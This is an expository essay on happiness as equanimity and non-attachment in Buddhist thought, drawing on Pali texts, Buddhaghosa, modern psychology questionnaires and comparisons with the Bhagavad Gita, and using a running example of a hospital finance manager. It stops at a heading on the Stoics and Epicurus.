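# Happiness as equanimity and non-attachment in Buddhist and other contemplative traditions

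## What Buddhists, philosophers and psychologists mean by happiness

Equanimity and non-attachment are closely related ideals in Buddhism, and Hindu, Greek, Daoist, Christian and Sufi writers describe similar ones. Equanimity is an even-minded attitude to experiences, whether pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. Non-attachment means relating to experience flexibly, without clinging to it or suppressing it. Buddhist teachers, and some teachers in the other traditions, hold that the best happiness comes from having these qualities of mind, and that pleasure and success cannot provide it. Philosophers have asked whether this makes sense as an account of a good life. Psychologists have written questionnaires to measure both qualities and studied meditators to see whether practice changes them.

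Philosophers use the word "happiness" in two senses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011). In one sense it names a state of mind, and whether someone is happy is a question for psychology, as it is with depression. In the other it means a life that goes well for the person living it, so calling someone happy is a value judgement. Two people could agree about Genghis Khan's moods and still disagree about whether he had a happy life, because one thinks that getting what you want is what matters and the other thinks a life of evildoing is a sad one, however successful. Philosophers now mostly use "well-being" for this second sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Well-Being* describes as what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person". A Buddhist teacher who says that a calm person is happy could be describing the person's state of mind or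 making the much stronger claim that the person's life is going well.

### Pleasure, met wants, life satisfaction and human capacities

Suppose Marta, who works in a hospital's finance office, is promoted to head of the office. She is delighted, earns more and likes the work. Two years later the hospital merges with another and she loses the post. How good was the promotion for her? There are four common ways to answer.

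Hedonism is the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham, who gave the theory its simplest form, measured a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. John Stuart Mill later added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could outweigh any amount of basic animal pleasure. A hedonist would add up Marta's delight at the news and her enjoyment of two years' work, subtract the late evenings and the misery of the redundancy, and call the promotion good for her if the total was higher than it would have been in her old job.

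Want-satisfaction theory, which philosophers more often call "desire theory", is the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants. The person must actually get it, not just feel that they have. If Marta's promotion letter had been a clerical error that nobody noticed for a month, she would have enjoyed the month, but her want would not have been satisfied. Economists took to this kind of theory because they can observe what people choose, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. Its defenders disagree about which wants count. Some count whatever a person wants now, others give priority to wants about the shape of a whole life, and others count what the person would want if fully informed. On that last version, the promotion does less for Marta if she would never have wanted it had she known about the evenings.

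Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how well their life is going, which survey researchers measure by asking. Philosophers mostly discuss it as an account of happiness in the sense of a state of mind, though L. W. Sumner built a theory of well-being on it. Marta might give her life eight out of ten after the promotion and four after the merger, but the number depends on what she counts as a good enough life as well as on what happens to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life after the diagnosis than before, because he now looks at it with gratitude and fortitude in mind, though he may still believe he is worse off. Any practice that changes how people look at their lives could have the same effect.

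The last answer goes back to Aristotle, for whom a good life consists in virtuous activity or, more broadly, in the exercise of human capacities. Philosophers call the modern version perfectionism and usually class it as an objective list theory, on which some things, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On this view, the promotion was good for Marta if it drew on judgement and fairness that her old job did not use. How she bears the loss would matter too, since courage and good temper are virtues.

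Which things are good for people is a separate question from what makes them good. A hedonist could hold that equanimity is good for Marta because it is pleasant, a want-satisfaction theorist because she wants it, and a perfectionist because it perfects her nature. Praise of equanimity is therefore not by itself a rival theory of well-being. As an account of a state of mind, the idea of happiness as equanimity is closest to what philosophers call the emotional state view, on which happiness is a person's emotional condition as a whole, including tranquillity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Happiness* classes a popular book by Matthieu Ricard under this view. Ricard is a Buddhist monk at Shechen Monastery in Kathmandu and has co-authored some of the psychological research.

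### The Buddha and the texts

"Buddha" is a title meaning "awakened one". The founder of Buddhism, Siddhattha Gotama (Siddhārtha Gautama in Sanskrit), taught in north-east India in the fifth century BCE. Recent research dates his life to about 484–404 BCE, according to Smarthistory's *The Buddha and Buddhist sacred texts*, although two Buddhist traditions give dates for his death that are more than a century apart. In the story told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha*, he left a wealthy household, a wife and a young son to look for an end to suffering, studied with wandering ascetics, found their teachings inadequate, worked out his own and taught for 45 years. His teaching is usually summarised as the four noble truths: there is suffering, it has causes, it can cease, and there is a path to its ceasing.

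The Buddha's followers recited his discourses from memory, and nobody wrote them down until several centuries after his death. The early collections survive in Pali and in Chinese translation, languages he probably did not speak, and the collections disagree in places. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha (c. 500s B.C.E.)* reports that most scholars doubt anyone can now recover exactly what he taught. "The Buddha said" therefore means that an early text credits him with the words.

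Theravāda, the school of Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia, takes the Pali texts as its scripture. Mahāyāna is a later and broader movement whose additional discourses survive in Sanskrit, Tibetan and Chinese. Tibetan Buddhism belongs to Mahāyāna and has had a large influence on the psychology of happiness. For example, *Buddhist and Psychological Perspectives on Emotions and Well-Being* (2005) grew out of a meeting between Western scientists and the Dalai Lama in 2000. The psychologists Ekman and Davidson wrote it with two Buddhist authors, Ricard and Alan Wallace.

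### Six Buddhist terms and one promotion

**Sukha** is the Pali and Sanskrit word for pleasant feeling, ease and, in some uses, lasting well-being. In the Buddhist Publication Society's *The Buddhist Concept of Happiness*, the monk Henepola Gunaratana distinguishes felt happiness, which always changes, from a higher happiness that is not a feeling and does not change. This higher happiness is nibbāna, the ending of craving. He grants that having money, spending it, earning it honestly and owing nothing are happiness of the changeable kind, so Marta's pleasure in the new salary from her promotion is sukha. Ekman and colleagues reserve the word for an enduring trait that arises from a balanced mind, and in that sense the promotion does not affect whether Marta has sukha.

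**Dukkha** means suffering or unsatisfactoriness, including the unsatisfactoriness of pleasant things that will not last. Ekman's group describe its deepest form as a basic vulnerability to suffering. Marta's new job involves dukkha even on the best day of her first month, because her contentment depends on something a merger can take away.

**Feeling tone** (vedanā) is the pleasant, unpleasant or neutral quality of an experience, before any reaction to it. In the Pali analysis, which counts the mind as a sixth sense, feeling tone arises whenever a sense, its object and the matching kind of consciousness come together, so every experience has one. For Marta, the promotion letter has a pleasant tone, the redundancy notice an unpleasant one, and a memo about parking a neutral one.

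**Craving** (taṇhā) is the demand that a pleasant experience continue or an unpleasant one stop. Marta's enjoyment of her job is feeling tone; craving begins when she needs the job to go on, follows every rumour about the merger and resents the colleague who might replace her. Psychologists use the word more narrowly, for strong urges towards things like drugs and gambling. *Reliability and validity of an equanimity questionnaire* (Juneau, Pellerin and colleagues, 2020) gives striving for a promotion as an example of craving in the wide Buddhist sense. That is a little too simple, because Buddhist texts also recognise wholesome desire (chanda), the intention to act well, and Marta could work hard for the post because she would run the office fairly.

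**Equanimity** (upekkhā) is harder to define because Buddhists use the Pali word for several things. Juneau's group list three. The first is neutral feeling, such as Marta's about the parking memo, which is no achievement. The second is an even goodwill towards all living beings, which meditators cultivate together with loving-kindness, compassion and joy. Marta would extend it to the colleague who got the merged job. The third, which psychologists study, is a balanced attitude to whatever happens. *Moving beyond Mindfulness* (Desbordes et al., 2014) defines it as an even-minded state or tendency towards all experiences or objects, regardless of where they come from or how pleasant they are. Nyanaponika Thera, in *Contemplation on The Four Sublime States*, describes a balance of mind amid success and failure, gain and loss. If Marta had this attitude, she would open the promotion letter and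 the redundancy notice in much the same spirit, although she would welcome one and be hurt by the other.

**Non-attachment**, in the modern sense described in *Toward Greater Clarity in Defining and Understanding Nonattachment* (Tremblay, Van Gordon and Elander, 2024), means letting go of how things ought to be and engaging fully with how they are. Marta takes the post, plans for it and works at it, but does not treat the title as part of who she is, so losing it can make her sad without making her feel cheated. Historical teachers often asked for far more. Tremblay and colleagues note that the older guidance verged on asceticism, asking people to give up goods and even family, and Gunaratana quotes a Pali verse in praise of living without possessions. A monk who held this view might have told Marta to leave the finance office altogether. Psychologists' questionnaires measure the milder,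 modern sense, so good results with them are little evidence for the monk's advice.

### Indifference, suppression and attachment theory

Equanimity is most often misread as indifference, partly because of translation. Traditional scholars in Myanmar translated upekkhā (equanimity) with a word for "indifference", according to Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Perfection of Equanimity*, which also includes a warning against taking this to mean negligence, since a person with equanimity still pays attention to things. The *Visuddhimagga*, a Theravāda meditation manual that Wisdom Library publishes in translation, gives each of the four attitudes to living beings a "near enemy", a quality easily mistaken for it. Greed, for example, is the near enemy of loving-kindness. For equanimity, the American meditation teacher Donald Rothberg names indifference, denial, resignation and complacency as things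 to watch for. If Marta were non-attached rather than indifferent, she would still care a good deal whether the nurses got paid on time. Tremblay and colleagues note more generally that Buddhists join non-attachment to compassion, which rules out aloofness.

Suppression is harder to spot from outside. Marta could go to her own leaving party with a fixed smile and refuse to think about the job ever again, and her friends might admire her calm. Buddhist training instead involves examining destructive states. Ekman and colleagues describe its first task as finding out how these states arise, what they feel like and how they affect oneself and others over time. Tremblay's group see a partial parallel in Acceptance and Commitment Therapy, a form of psychotherapy in which a patient learns to replace "I am a bad person" with "I am experiencing the thought that I am a bad person". The patient still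 has the thought but believes it less.

Developmental psychologists use "attachment" in a different sense from Buddhists. They study how the care infants receive shapes their relationships as adults, and they consider secure attachment good. *Comparing Attachment Theory and Buddhist Psychology* (Sahdra and Shaver, 2013) contrasts two kinds of security. In attachment theory, security rests on seeing oneself as someone whom others have reliably loved, while in Buddhist psychology it is freedom from rigid views of oneself and others. The paper reports that the two are also empirically distinct. So Marta can be securely attached to her husband and non-attached about her job. She can also be non-attached about her marriage, if that means loving him in the knowledge that he will die.

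### How to read a questionnaire study

Much of the evidence on these ideas comes from questionnaires, such as the EQUA-S, built by Juneau and colleagues. They drew up 42 statements, such as "Whatever happens I remain serene", kept 25, and asked 265 adults in France how often each was true of them, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then used *factor analysis* to find which statements people tend to answer alike. Each statement gets a loading, a number for how closely it goes with its group, and the team ended with eight statements for even-mindedness, with loadings from 0.55 to 0.72 in absolute value. *Internal consistency* is how closely the answers to a scale's statements are related, usually measured by Cronbach's alpha, $\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$, where $k$ is the number of statements, $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of the answers to each and $\sigma_T^2$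 the variance of the total score. Researchers generally like to see 0.7 or more, and the eight statements reached 0.85 in one half of the sample and 0.73 in the other. But alpha also rises with the number of statements (twenty with an average correlation of only 0.2 give about 0.83), and a high value does not show that the statements are about equanimity. A *correlation*, $r$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two scores are related. Juneau's team cite one of 0.47 in absolute value between mindfulness and neuroticism, the tendency to worry and distress. Squaring it gives 0.22, the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other, but this doesn't show which causes which. A *test–retest correlation* compares the same people's scores on two occasions, and a high one suggests that the scale measures a lasting trait and not a passing mood. *Effect size* is how big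 a difference is, which is separate from how sure one can be that it isn't due to chance. The most common version, $d$, is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, so $d=0.5$ is a gap of half a standard deviation. Nearly all of these scores are *self-report*, and people report their own feelings imperfectly. Ekman and colleagues cite findings that most people report only their most recent or most intense emotions. Meditators may be better observers of their own minds, which Ekman's group hoped to test, but they have also spent years hearing that serenity is the goal, and that alone could raise their scores on a statement about staying serene.

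## How craving spoils pleasure, and what Buddhist texts say remains without it

In the early discourses, craving is one step in a sequence. Contact, the meeting of sense, object and consciousness, gives rise to a feeling tone. Craving follows the feeling tone, clinging follows craving, and distress follows clinging. The full list has twelve links and also serves to explain rebirth, but these five are enough to show how a pleasure leads to distress.

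Gunaratana's essay for the Buddhist Publication Society includes a passage from the Mahānidāna Sutta that gives the later steps. The Buddha tells his attendant Ānanda that craving leads to pursuit, pursuit to gain, gain to decision-making, and so on through desire, attachment, possessiveness, stinginess and the guarding of what one has, until people quarrel, slander each other and take up clubs. Suppose the hospital's director praises Marta for cutting the bill for agency staff. She enjoys the praise and wants more, so she looks for other savings and finds some. She decides that she is good at saving money, and starts to think of the savings as hers. When a junior colleague finds a cheaper supplier, she leaves his name out of her report, and by the summer they are arguing about whose idea it was.

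Marta is already worse off, though she has lost nothing yet. Bodhi (2001), in *The Good, The Beautiful, and The True*, explains this by saying that people who get what they crave soon crave something else. Ricard (2011), in *The Dalai Lama*, tells of a friend in Hong Kong who meant to save a million dollars, stop work and be happy. Ten years later the friend had three million and said he had wasted ten years of his life. Holding on to things also takes effort. Gunaratana says that getting something perishable makes a person unhappier than not getting it. That can't be true in general, because it depends on how much the person enjoyed the thing and how much losing it hurt, and he offers no way to compare the two. Bodhi's evidence is also thin. He asks readers to imagine the sedatives and antidepressants in the medicine cabinets of the rich, but some rich people are unhappy for reasons unrelated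 to craving.

### The two arrows

The best-known account of the step from feeling tone to craving is about pain. It comes from the *Sallatha Sutta* (SN 36.6; SN, MN and AN are three of the Pali collections), available in Nyanaponika's translation on Access to Insight. The Buddha asks his monks how a well-taught disciple differs from an untaught person, since both have pleasant, painful and neutral feelings. When bodily pain touches the untaught person, he worries, laments and beats his breast, so he has a mental feeling as well as a bodily one, like a man hit by one arrow and then a second. The disciple has only the bodily feeling.

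If Marta gets a toothache during the week of the annual budget, the pain in her jaw is the first arrow. The second is her anger at the timing and at herself for cancelling her dentist appointment.

The untaught person then resists the pain, the Buddha says, and each time he strengthens his tendency to resist. He also seeks sense pleasure because he knows no other way out of pain, and this strengthens his tendency to lust after pleasant feelings. When Marta opens a bottle of wine, for example, she will want it sooner next time. On this account, much of the craving for pleasure starts as an attempt to escape pain. The untaught person also doesn't understand how feelings arise and end, so neutral ones leave him with a tendency to ignorance. A Chinese version, translated in Dharma Pearls' *The Related Discourses*, has the same image, with poisoned arrows, and lists craving, dislike and delusion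 as what binds people to their feelings. Two communities that passed the discourse down separately both kept the comparison, so it is probably old.

Practice therefore aims at the gap between feeling tone and craving. Nobody can prevent contact altogether, and the disciple in the discourse still feels pain. In Access to Insight's *Contemplation of Feeling*, Nyanaponika tells meditators to notice a feeling when it first arises, register whether it is pleasant, painful or neutral, and keep watching until it ends, so that they catch it before it grows into an unwholesome emotion. He advises against producing feelings on purpose, since daily life supplies plenty. But the person struck by only one arrow is a "noble disciple", which in these texts means someone well along the path. The discourse gives a beginner no reason to expect the same result from two weeks of breath meditation.

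### Three kinds of dukkha

Removing the second arrow does not remove all dukkha. In *Stress*, a translation of SN 38.14, a wanderer asks Sāriputta, one of the Buddha's chief disciples, what dukkha is. Sāriputta names three forms: the dukkha of pain, the dukkha of change and the dukkha of "fabrication", meaning everything that depends on conditions. He does not explain them, but notes at Access to Insight on a parallel passage do. The dukkha of pain is bodily or mental pain. The dukkha of change applies to pleasant feelings, because they cause pain when they change. The dukkha of fabrication includes even neutral experiences, since nothing that depends on conditions can give final satisfaction.

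Craving explains some kinds of dukkha better than others. In the dukkha of change, such as Marta's distress at losing her job, some of the pain comes from having demanded that the job last, and she could in principle have enjoyed it without that demand. It is unclear from the notes whether the end of a pleasure would still hurt if nobody had craved it, but the two arrows suggest that it would hurt much less. The dukkha of conditioned things, however, would apply even to a perfectly calm person who craved nothing, for as long as she had experiences at all. The later parts of the Buddha's teaching go well beyond a calm attitude, so they will baffle a reader who thinks the whole problem is one of attitude.

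### Wanting to act well

Buddhists hold that craving causes a lot of trouble, but not that people should want nothing. Ekman and colleagues describe craving as a concern with getting or keeping some desirable thing for "me" and "mine". They say a person who craves something exaggerates its good qualities, overlooks its bad ones and mistakes it for the source of her well-being. They add that even mild craving harms people, whereas Aristotle considered an emotion healthy if it wasn't excessive or out of place. A wish to do something well doesn't fit any part of this description of craving.

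The fifth-century monk Buddhaghosa, who wrote the *Visuddhimagga*, says that the four attitudes to living beings begin with desire of this second sort. In edhamma's *The Divine Abidings*, an English version of his chapter on them, the beginning of all four is "zeal consisting in desire to act", where "zeal" translates *chanda*, wholesome desire. So a meditator who wanted nothing could not start on loving-kindness, one of the four. The texts also approve of some enjoyment. In Access to Insight's *Dutiya Sukha Sutta*, Sāriputta says that delighting in the teaching is pleasant and not delighting in it is painful.

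Effort is fine in the right amount. In *The Ten Kinds of Equanimity (Upekkhā)*, Murphy (2017) retells the Buddha's advice to a monk named Soṇa that too much energy makes a meditator restless and too little makes him lazy, just as a lute is unplayable if its strings are too tight or too loose.

The Pali words for desire don't divide neatly into good and bad. Chanda on its own is neutral, but it is also the "desire" in the sequence that ends with people taking up clubs. Whether a desire is wholesome depends on what the person wants and how she responds when she doesn't get it. Marta wants the nurses' overtime paid by Friday. If the payroll system fails on Thursday night, wholesome desire keeps her at her desk until it works. If she is mainly bothered that the director will think less of her, craving is there too. She would look much the same to a colleague in either case, and she may not be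 sure herself whether she is craving.

People have long worried that wanting to be rid of craving is one more craving. The Buddhist answer is that the wish to practise is a tool that the practitioner puts down at the end. Murphy connects this with the Buddha's comparison of his teaching to a raft, and with a discourse (MN 106) in which a monk reaches nibbāna only because he does not delight in the equanimity he has gained or hold on to it. The answer works if a want can lapse once it has served its purpose, as ordinary wants often do, but it would fail for someone who wanted equanimity the way Marta wanted praise.

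### From sense pleasure to cessation

The fullest ranking of pleasures is in MN 59, which the American monk Thanissaro translates as *Many Things to Be Felt*. A carpenter named Pañcakaṅga and a monk named Udāyin disagree about how many kinds of feeling the Buddha teaches. Udāyin says three: pleasure, pain and neither. The carpenter says two, because the Buddha has called the neutral kind a peaceful and sublime pleasure. When Ānanda reports the argument, the Buddha says that both are right, and that he has counted from two to a hundred and eight kinds in different contexts.

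He then starts with sense pleasure, which he agrees is a pleasure. He denies that it is the highest, because another is "more excellent" and "more sublime", and he says the same of each pleasure in turn until he reaches the last. The pleasures above sense pleasure are the four jhānas, which are states of deep meditative absorption, then four "formless" states, in which the meditator no longer perceives physical things, and finally the cessation of perception and feeling. The last column of the table comes from Sāriputta's argument in AN 9.34, titled *Unbinding* in Thanissaro's translation, which is his word for nibbāna.

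| Stage | What the meditator experiences | What would disturb it |
|---|---|---|
| Sense pleasure | Agreeable sights, sounds, smells, tastes and touches | (Sāriputta gives none) |
| First jhāna | Rapture and pleasure that come from seclusion, with deliberate thinking | Perceptions to do with sense pleasure |
| Second jhāna | Rapture and pleasure that come from concentration; the thinking has stopped | Deliberate thinking |
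| Third jhāna | Pleasure in the body, with equanimity and mindfulness; rapture has faded | Rapture |
| Fourth jhāna | Neither pleasure nor pain; pure equanimity and mindfulness | Taking note of the equanimity |
| Infinite space | Space without physical form | Physical form |
| Infinite consciousness | Consciousness without limit | Infinite space |
| Nothingness | "There is nothing" | Infinite consciousness |
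| Neither perception nor non-perception | Barely anything | Nothingness |
| Cessation of perception and feeling | Nothing | Nothing is left to disturb |

In the jhānas the meditator gives up thinking first, then rapture, then pleasure, and ends with equanimity. The Buddha seems to rank these states by how little disturbs them, not by how much pleasure they contain. Bentham, who counted intensity, would have put the third jhāna below the second and would not have known where to put the fourth. Neuroscientists have begun to record the brain activity of people who report jhānas, but the ranking still rests on practitioners' descriptions of the states.

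### Happiness with nothing felt

In MN 59, the Buddha expects members of other sects to ask how the last stage, the cessation of feeling, can be a pleasure. He answers that he applies the word not only to pleasant feeling but to pleasure wherever anyone finds it. This is not much help, because it does not explain why cessation counts as a pleasure at all.

Sāriputta does better in AN 9.34, where he tells a group of monks that nibbāna is pleasant. Udāyin asks what pleasure there can be where nothing is felt, and Sāriputta answers, "Just that is the pleasure here, my friend: where there is nothing felt." He explains that when thoughts of sense pleasure keep intruding on a monk in the first jhāna, they afflict him as pain would afflict a healthy person, and the Buddha has said that whatever afflicts is dukkha. A monk in the second jhāna is afflicted by deliberate thinking, though it was part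 of the first. Each later state is likewise better than the one before because it lacks something that turns out to have been a disturbance. Cessation removes the last disturbance, so nibbāna is pleasant for the same reason as the states below it.

Gunaratana quotes similes that rely on the same idea. The Buddha compares a meditator whose mind is free of greed, ill will, drowsiness, restlessness and doubt to a man who has paid off a debt, recovered from an illness, left prison, escaped slavery or crossed a desert safely. In each case the happiness is relief. But a man who leaves prison feels his relief, and so does a monk in the third jhāna. This is a difficulty for Sāriputta's argument, which extends a pattern found among felt states to one that nobody feels. Philosophers disagree about whether unfelt happiness is coherent.

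The traditional commentary on the *Bahuvedaniya Sutta* (MN 59), quoted in the notes to Nyanaponika's translation on Access to Insight, later named the two kinds of pleasure. "Felt" pleasure (vedayita-sukha) covers everything from the senses to the state of neither perception nor non-perception, and "unfelt" pleasure (avedayita-sukha) is that of cessation. Both count as pleasure because both are free of pain. This settles the sects' question by making sukha mean the absence of dukkha. By the same definition, the commentary counts the neutral feeling of the fourth jhāna as a pleasure because it is peaceful, which lends some support to the carpenter's view.

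Gunaratana equates the unfelt kind with nibbāna and ranks it higher because feelings give rise to desire and any happiness that consists of a feeling can turn into unhappiness. But a person attains nibbāna only after getting rid of every mental defilement, whereas cessation is a meditative state that a person enters and later leaves. Thanissaro notes that when the Buddha describes cessation in MN 59, he leaves out a phrase found in some other discourses, about the meditator seeing with discernment and so ending the mind's defilements for good. Sāriputta includes the phrase. Thanissaro suggests that the insight may not come automatically with cessation.

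### Four things called equanimity

Outside cessation, an awakened person still eats, talks and gets toothache, and the texts describe her as equanimous throughout. But upekkhā, the word for equanimity, also covers several lesser things. Murphy discusses each of the ten kinds that Buddhaghosa counted. Buddhaghosa says six of them are a single quality in different positions, as the same man may be a boy, a youth, a general and a king. He treats two more, both to do with insight into conditioned things, as one. The remaining two are the balance of effort that Soṇa learned, and neutral feeling.

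Neutral feeling is the third feeling tone, and everybody has it. In *The Basic Factors*, Thanissaro names even-mindedness as the other basic sense of "equanimity" in the Pali canon. A person can therefore be even-minded about severe pain, or have neutral feelings all day without being even-minded.

**Equanimity in the jhānas** is the even-minded sort. Buddhaghosa calls it impartiality "towards even the highest bliss". Without it, a monk who reached the third jhāna would have a new pleasure to crave. In the Pali and English text at tipitaka.theravada.su, he compares it to a crescent moon in the daytime. Equanimity is present in the first three jhānas, but deliberate thinking and other mental factors outshine it. In the fourth, neutral feeling acts like the night and makes equanimity clear. The attitude and the feeling occur together there, which may be why people easily confuse them elsewhere.

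**Equanimity towards living beings** is the last of the four "immeasurable" attitudes. Buddhaghosa says the meditator goes beyond the first three because wishes such as "may they be happy" keep his attention on people's enjoyment, and approval and resentment easily arise. The meditator starts with someone he feels neutral about, then extends the same attitude to a friend, a close companion, an enemy and finally himself. To support it, he reflects that beings are the owners of their deeds and that their happiness depends on what they have done. Buddhaghosa compares the four attitudes to those of a mother with four sons. She wants the small child to grow up, the sick one to recover and the young man to enjoy his youth, and she doesn't worry about the one who is busy with his own affairs.

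This is cooler than most modern descriptions, and Buddhaghosa knew that it was close to something worse, which he calls "the equanimity of unknowing". An ignorant person feels neutral about things because he doesn't notice what is good or bad about them. Real equanimity also passes over faults and virtues, so the two are harder to tell apart than equanimity and its opposites, greed and resentment. Marta might be calm because she doesn't know that the nurses' overtime pay is late, or because she knows, has done what she can and is waiting for the bank. Buddhaghosa's safeguard is that nobody can develop this equanimity without first developing the three warmer attitudes, just as a builder can't put up rafters without scaffolding and beams. That is a reason to distrust calm in someone who has never shown much kindness. It is less help to a person wondering about her own calm, since Buddhaghosa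 says that genuine equanimity also comes with neutral feeling.

The discourses describe **the balance of an awakened mind** in a monk who is "neither joyful nor saddened" when he sees, hears, smells, tastes, touches or thinks of something, and who stays equanimous, mindful and clearly aware. Buddhaghosa says only an arahant, a person who has ended craving, has this balance, and that such a mind keeps its natural purity whether the object is desirable or not. Unlike the fourth jhāna, it doesn't depend on sitting still. Murphy contrasts it with the householder's equanimity, which, in the Buddha's words, "does not transcend the form". The monk's equanimity rests on knowing that everything changes.

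### Householders, and the happiness they may have

The Buddha did not tell everybody to live like this. Gunaratana's four kinds of happiness for people with money come from a discourse in the AN collection, where spending money includes giving it to relatives, friends and charity. Bodhi gives most attention to one of the four, the happiness of blamelessness, which he says comes from keeping five precepts: not to kill, steal, lie, commit sexual misconduct or take intoxicants. He imagines a heroin smuggler with a chauffeur and expensive holidays, and is sure that the man can't be happy inside, knowing what he has done to people. Bodhi may well be wrong about some smugglers, but he is more convincing when he says that people who are hungry, ill or poor can't easily be happy, and that some material security is the foundation for developing the mind.

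Even so, these pleasures rank low. Mu Soeng, in *Wordly Happiness / Buddhist Happiness*, quotes a list that ranks the happiness of renunciation above that of the senses, and the happiness of the mind above that of the body. In MN 59 the Buddha calls sensual pleasure a pleasure and denies only that it is the highest. Gunaratana therefore goes too far when he says the Buddha never praised sensual pleasure as happiness, if he means that it isn't happiness at all. A verse he quotes from the *Dhammapada*, a popular Pali collection, recommends giving up a small pleasure for a great happiness, which makes sense only if the small pleasure was worth something.

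### Ricard's sukha and the older one

Ricard and Wallace wrote the Buddhist parts of the 2005 paper, and psychologists took up their account of sukha. They define it as a state of flourishing that comes from "mental balance and insight into the nature of reality". In his 2011 essay, Ricard repeats the definition, says that sukha includes compassion, inner peace, inner strength and inner freedom, and calls happiness a skill. He says that looking into one's own mind takes training, just as nobody expects to play a Mozart concerto by tapping the piano keys from time to time.

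Ricard distinguishes pleasure from happiness. Pleasure depends on time and place, and it wears out. A delicious meal becomes sickening if one keeps eating, and beautiful music would become unbearable after several days. Pleasure can also accompany cruelty and greed. But he thinks it is compatible with happiness, and he sees no reason to give up landscapes, swimming in the sea or the scent of a rose, provided they don't lead to craving.

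Mu Soeng objects to this kind of Buddhism and names Ricard as one of the people who helped make it popular. In Mu Soeng's reading, the Buddha taught disenchantment and dispassion, and modern Buddhists have turned that into a way to feel good. On pleasure, I think the evidence is mixed, and Ricard has a better case than Mu Soeng allows. According to a verse from AN 6.63, which Thanissaro quotes in his notes to AN 9.34, sensuality lies in a person's passion and not in "the beautiful sensual pleasures found in the world". The beautiful things stay as they are, and the wise subdue their desire for them. This is very close to Ricard's point about the rose. Still, the Buddha was usually talking to monks, who had given up most of these pleasures along with the craving for them.

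Ricard and the Pali texts differ more over sadness. Ricard describes the Dalai Lama in 2008, after the Chinese authorities had killed hundreds of unarmed Tibetans. The Dalai Lama felt deep sorrow and powerlessness but said he could still find equanimity and inner peace. He has also said that he weeps every morning in meditation when he thinks of the suffering of living beings. Ricard thinks sukha can include sadness but not despair. The arahant of the Pali texts is "neither joyful nor saddened", and Buddhaghosa says that compassion has failed when it produces sorrow. A defender of Ricard could reply that the grief Buddhaghosa describes in that chapter is over things a person wanted for himself, while the Dalai Lama weeps over the suffering of others. Ekman and colleagues also say that they are presenting the Indo-Tibetan tradition, which developed long after the Pali discourses, so their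 account needn't agree with those texts.

The 2005 account also leaves out unfelt happiness. It describes sukha as pervading all experience, whereas Sāriputta found happiness where there was no experience. A study showing that meditators are more contented would therefore support Ricard's claim but would not bear on Sāriputta's. The account uses sukha more narrowly than MN 59, which applies the word to everything from a good dinner to cessation.

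Rebirth is missing too. In Access to Insight's *Pathama Sukha Sutta*, when a wanderer asks Sāriputta what is pleasant and what is painful, he answers that rebirth is painful and non-rebirth is pleasant. Bodhi leaves rebirth aside for most of his essay to start from what readers can see for themselves, but he warns that removing it for good leaves an "eviscerated" version of the teaching. Buddhaghosa's reason for being calm about what happens to other people is that their own deeds, in this life and earlier ones, decide it. A teacher who doesn't believe that needs another reason, such as how little Marta can do about the merger, but that reason doesn't apply when she can do something.

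## Non-attachment in Hindu, Greek, Daoist, Christian and Sufi thought

Buddhist texts trace distress to craving, and teachers in at least six other traditions also praised a mind that gain and loss do not upset. They disagreed about what one must let go of to reach that state, what one may keep, and why the state is good.

| | What a person lets go | What she keeps | Why the result is good |
|---|---|---|---|
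| Krishna, in the *Bhagavad Gita* | Attachment to results | Her duty, even in war | It leads to knowledge of God or the self |
| The Stoics | Passions, and the false beliefs behind them | Sensible efforts to stay healthy; joy in virtue | It is part of virtue |
| Epicurus | Groundless desires; fear of the gods and of death | Simple pleasures, and luxuries when they turn up | It is the highest pleasure |
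| Zhuangzi | Likes and dislikes that harm her inwardly | Ordinary feeling, including the first shock of grief | It keeps her unharmed and at ease with change |
| Meister Eckhart | Self-will and affection for created things | Work and love of other people | It makes her like God |
| Ignatius of Loyola | Any fixed preference for health, wealth, honour or long life | Whatever helps her to serve God | It leaves her free to choose God's service |
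| Sufis | Resentment of what God decrees | Prayer, and hatred of wrongdoing | It comes from loving God |

### Duty without attachment in the Bhagavad Gita

The *Bhagavad Gita* is a Hindu scripture in Sanskrit verse, set on a battlefield. The warrior Arjuna sees his relatives in the enemy army and loses heart. In Nirmalananda Giri's *Bhagavad Gita* (2004), an English version for singing, Arjuna says he would be happier if they killed him unarmed, then throws away his bow and sinks down in sorrow.

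Arjuna's charioteer is Krishna, who is God in human form, and Krishna's reply to him takes up most of chapter 2 of the Bhagavad Gita. Krishna says that the self is never born and never dies, so no weapon can destroy it, and that a warrior has a duty to fight in a just war. Arjuna has a right to the action but not to its fruits, or results. In the next verse, 2.48, Krishna defines yoga as evenness of mind. In Swami Swarupananda's 1909 translation, reprinted in bhagavadgita-fyi's *BG 2.48*, he tells Arjuna to work "being the same in success and failure".

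Commentators differ over how much Arjuna has to give up. Mukundananda, in *Bhagavad Gita*, says Arjuna must drop his attachment to success and failure but keep doing his duty. According to a traditional commentary, *2.48 yoga-sthaḥ kuru karmāṇi (Original)*, he must also renounce attachment to his realm and relations, and still go to war. Ramsukhdas, in *Srimad Bhagavadgita*, adds that evenness of mind has to last from the beginning of an action to its end, or attraction and repulsion will come back.

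It may be hard to do a job well without caring whether it succeeds, since an archer who doesn't mind missing will probably miss. Krishna therefore needs to distinguish aiming at a result from depending on it for one's peace of mind, much as Buddhists distinguish wholesome desire from craving. An accountant could check the year-end accounts three times because they ought to be right, and still not lose sleep if the auditors found a mistake.

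Krishna's account of how attachment arises and causes harm also resembles the Buddhist one. Near the end of chapter 2 he says that dwelling on the objects of the senses leads to attachment, attachment to desire, desire to anger, and anger to confusion and ruin. But he uses these teachings to persuade Arjuna to fight his own cousins, whereas the first Buddhist precept is not to kill. He also relies on an undying self, which most Buddhists deny exists. And for Ramsukhdas, evenness of mind is a step towards what he calls "God-realization or Self-realization".

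### The Stoics on health and Epicurus on bread

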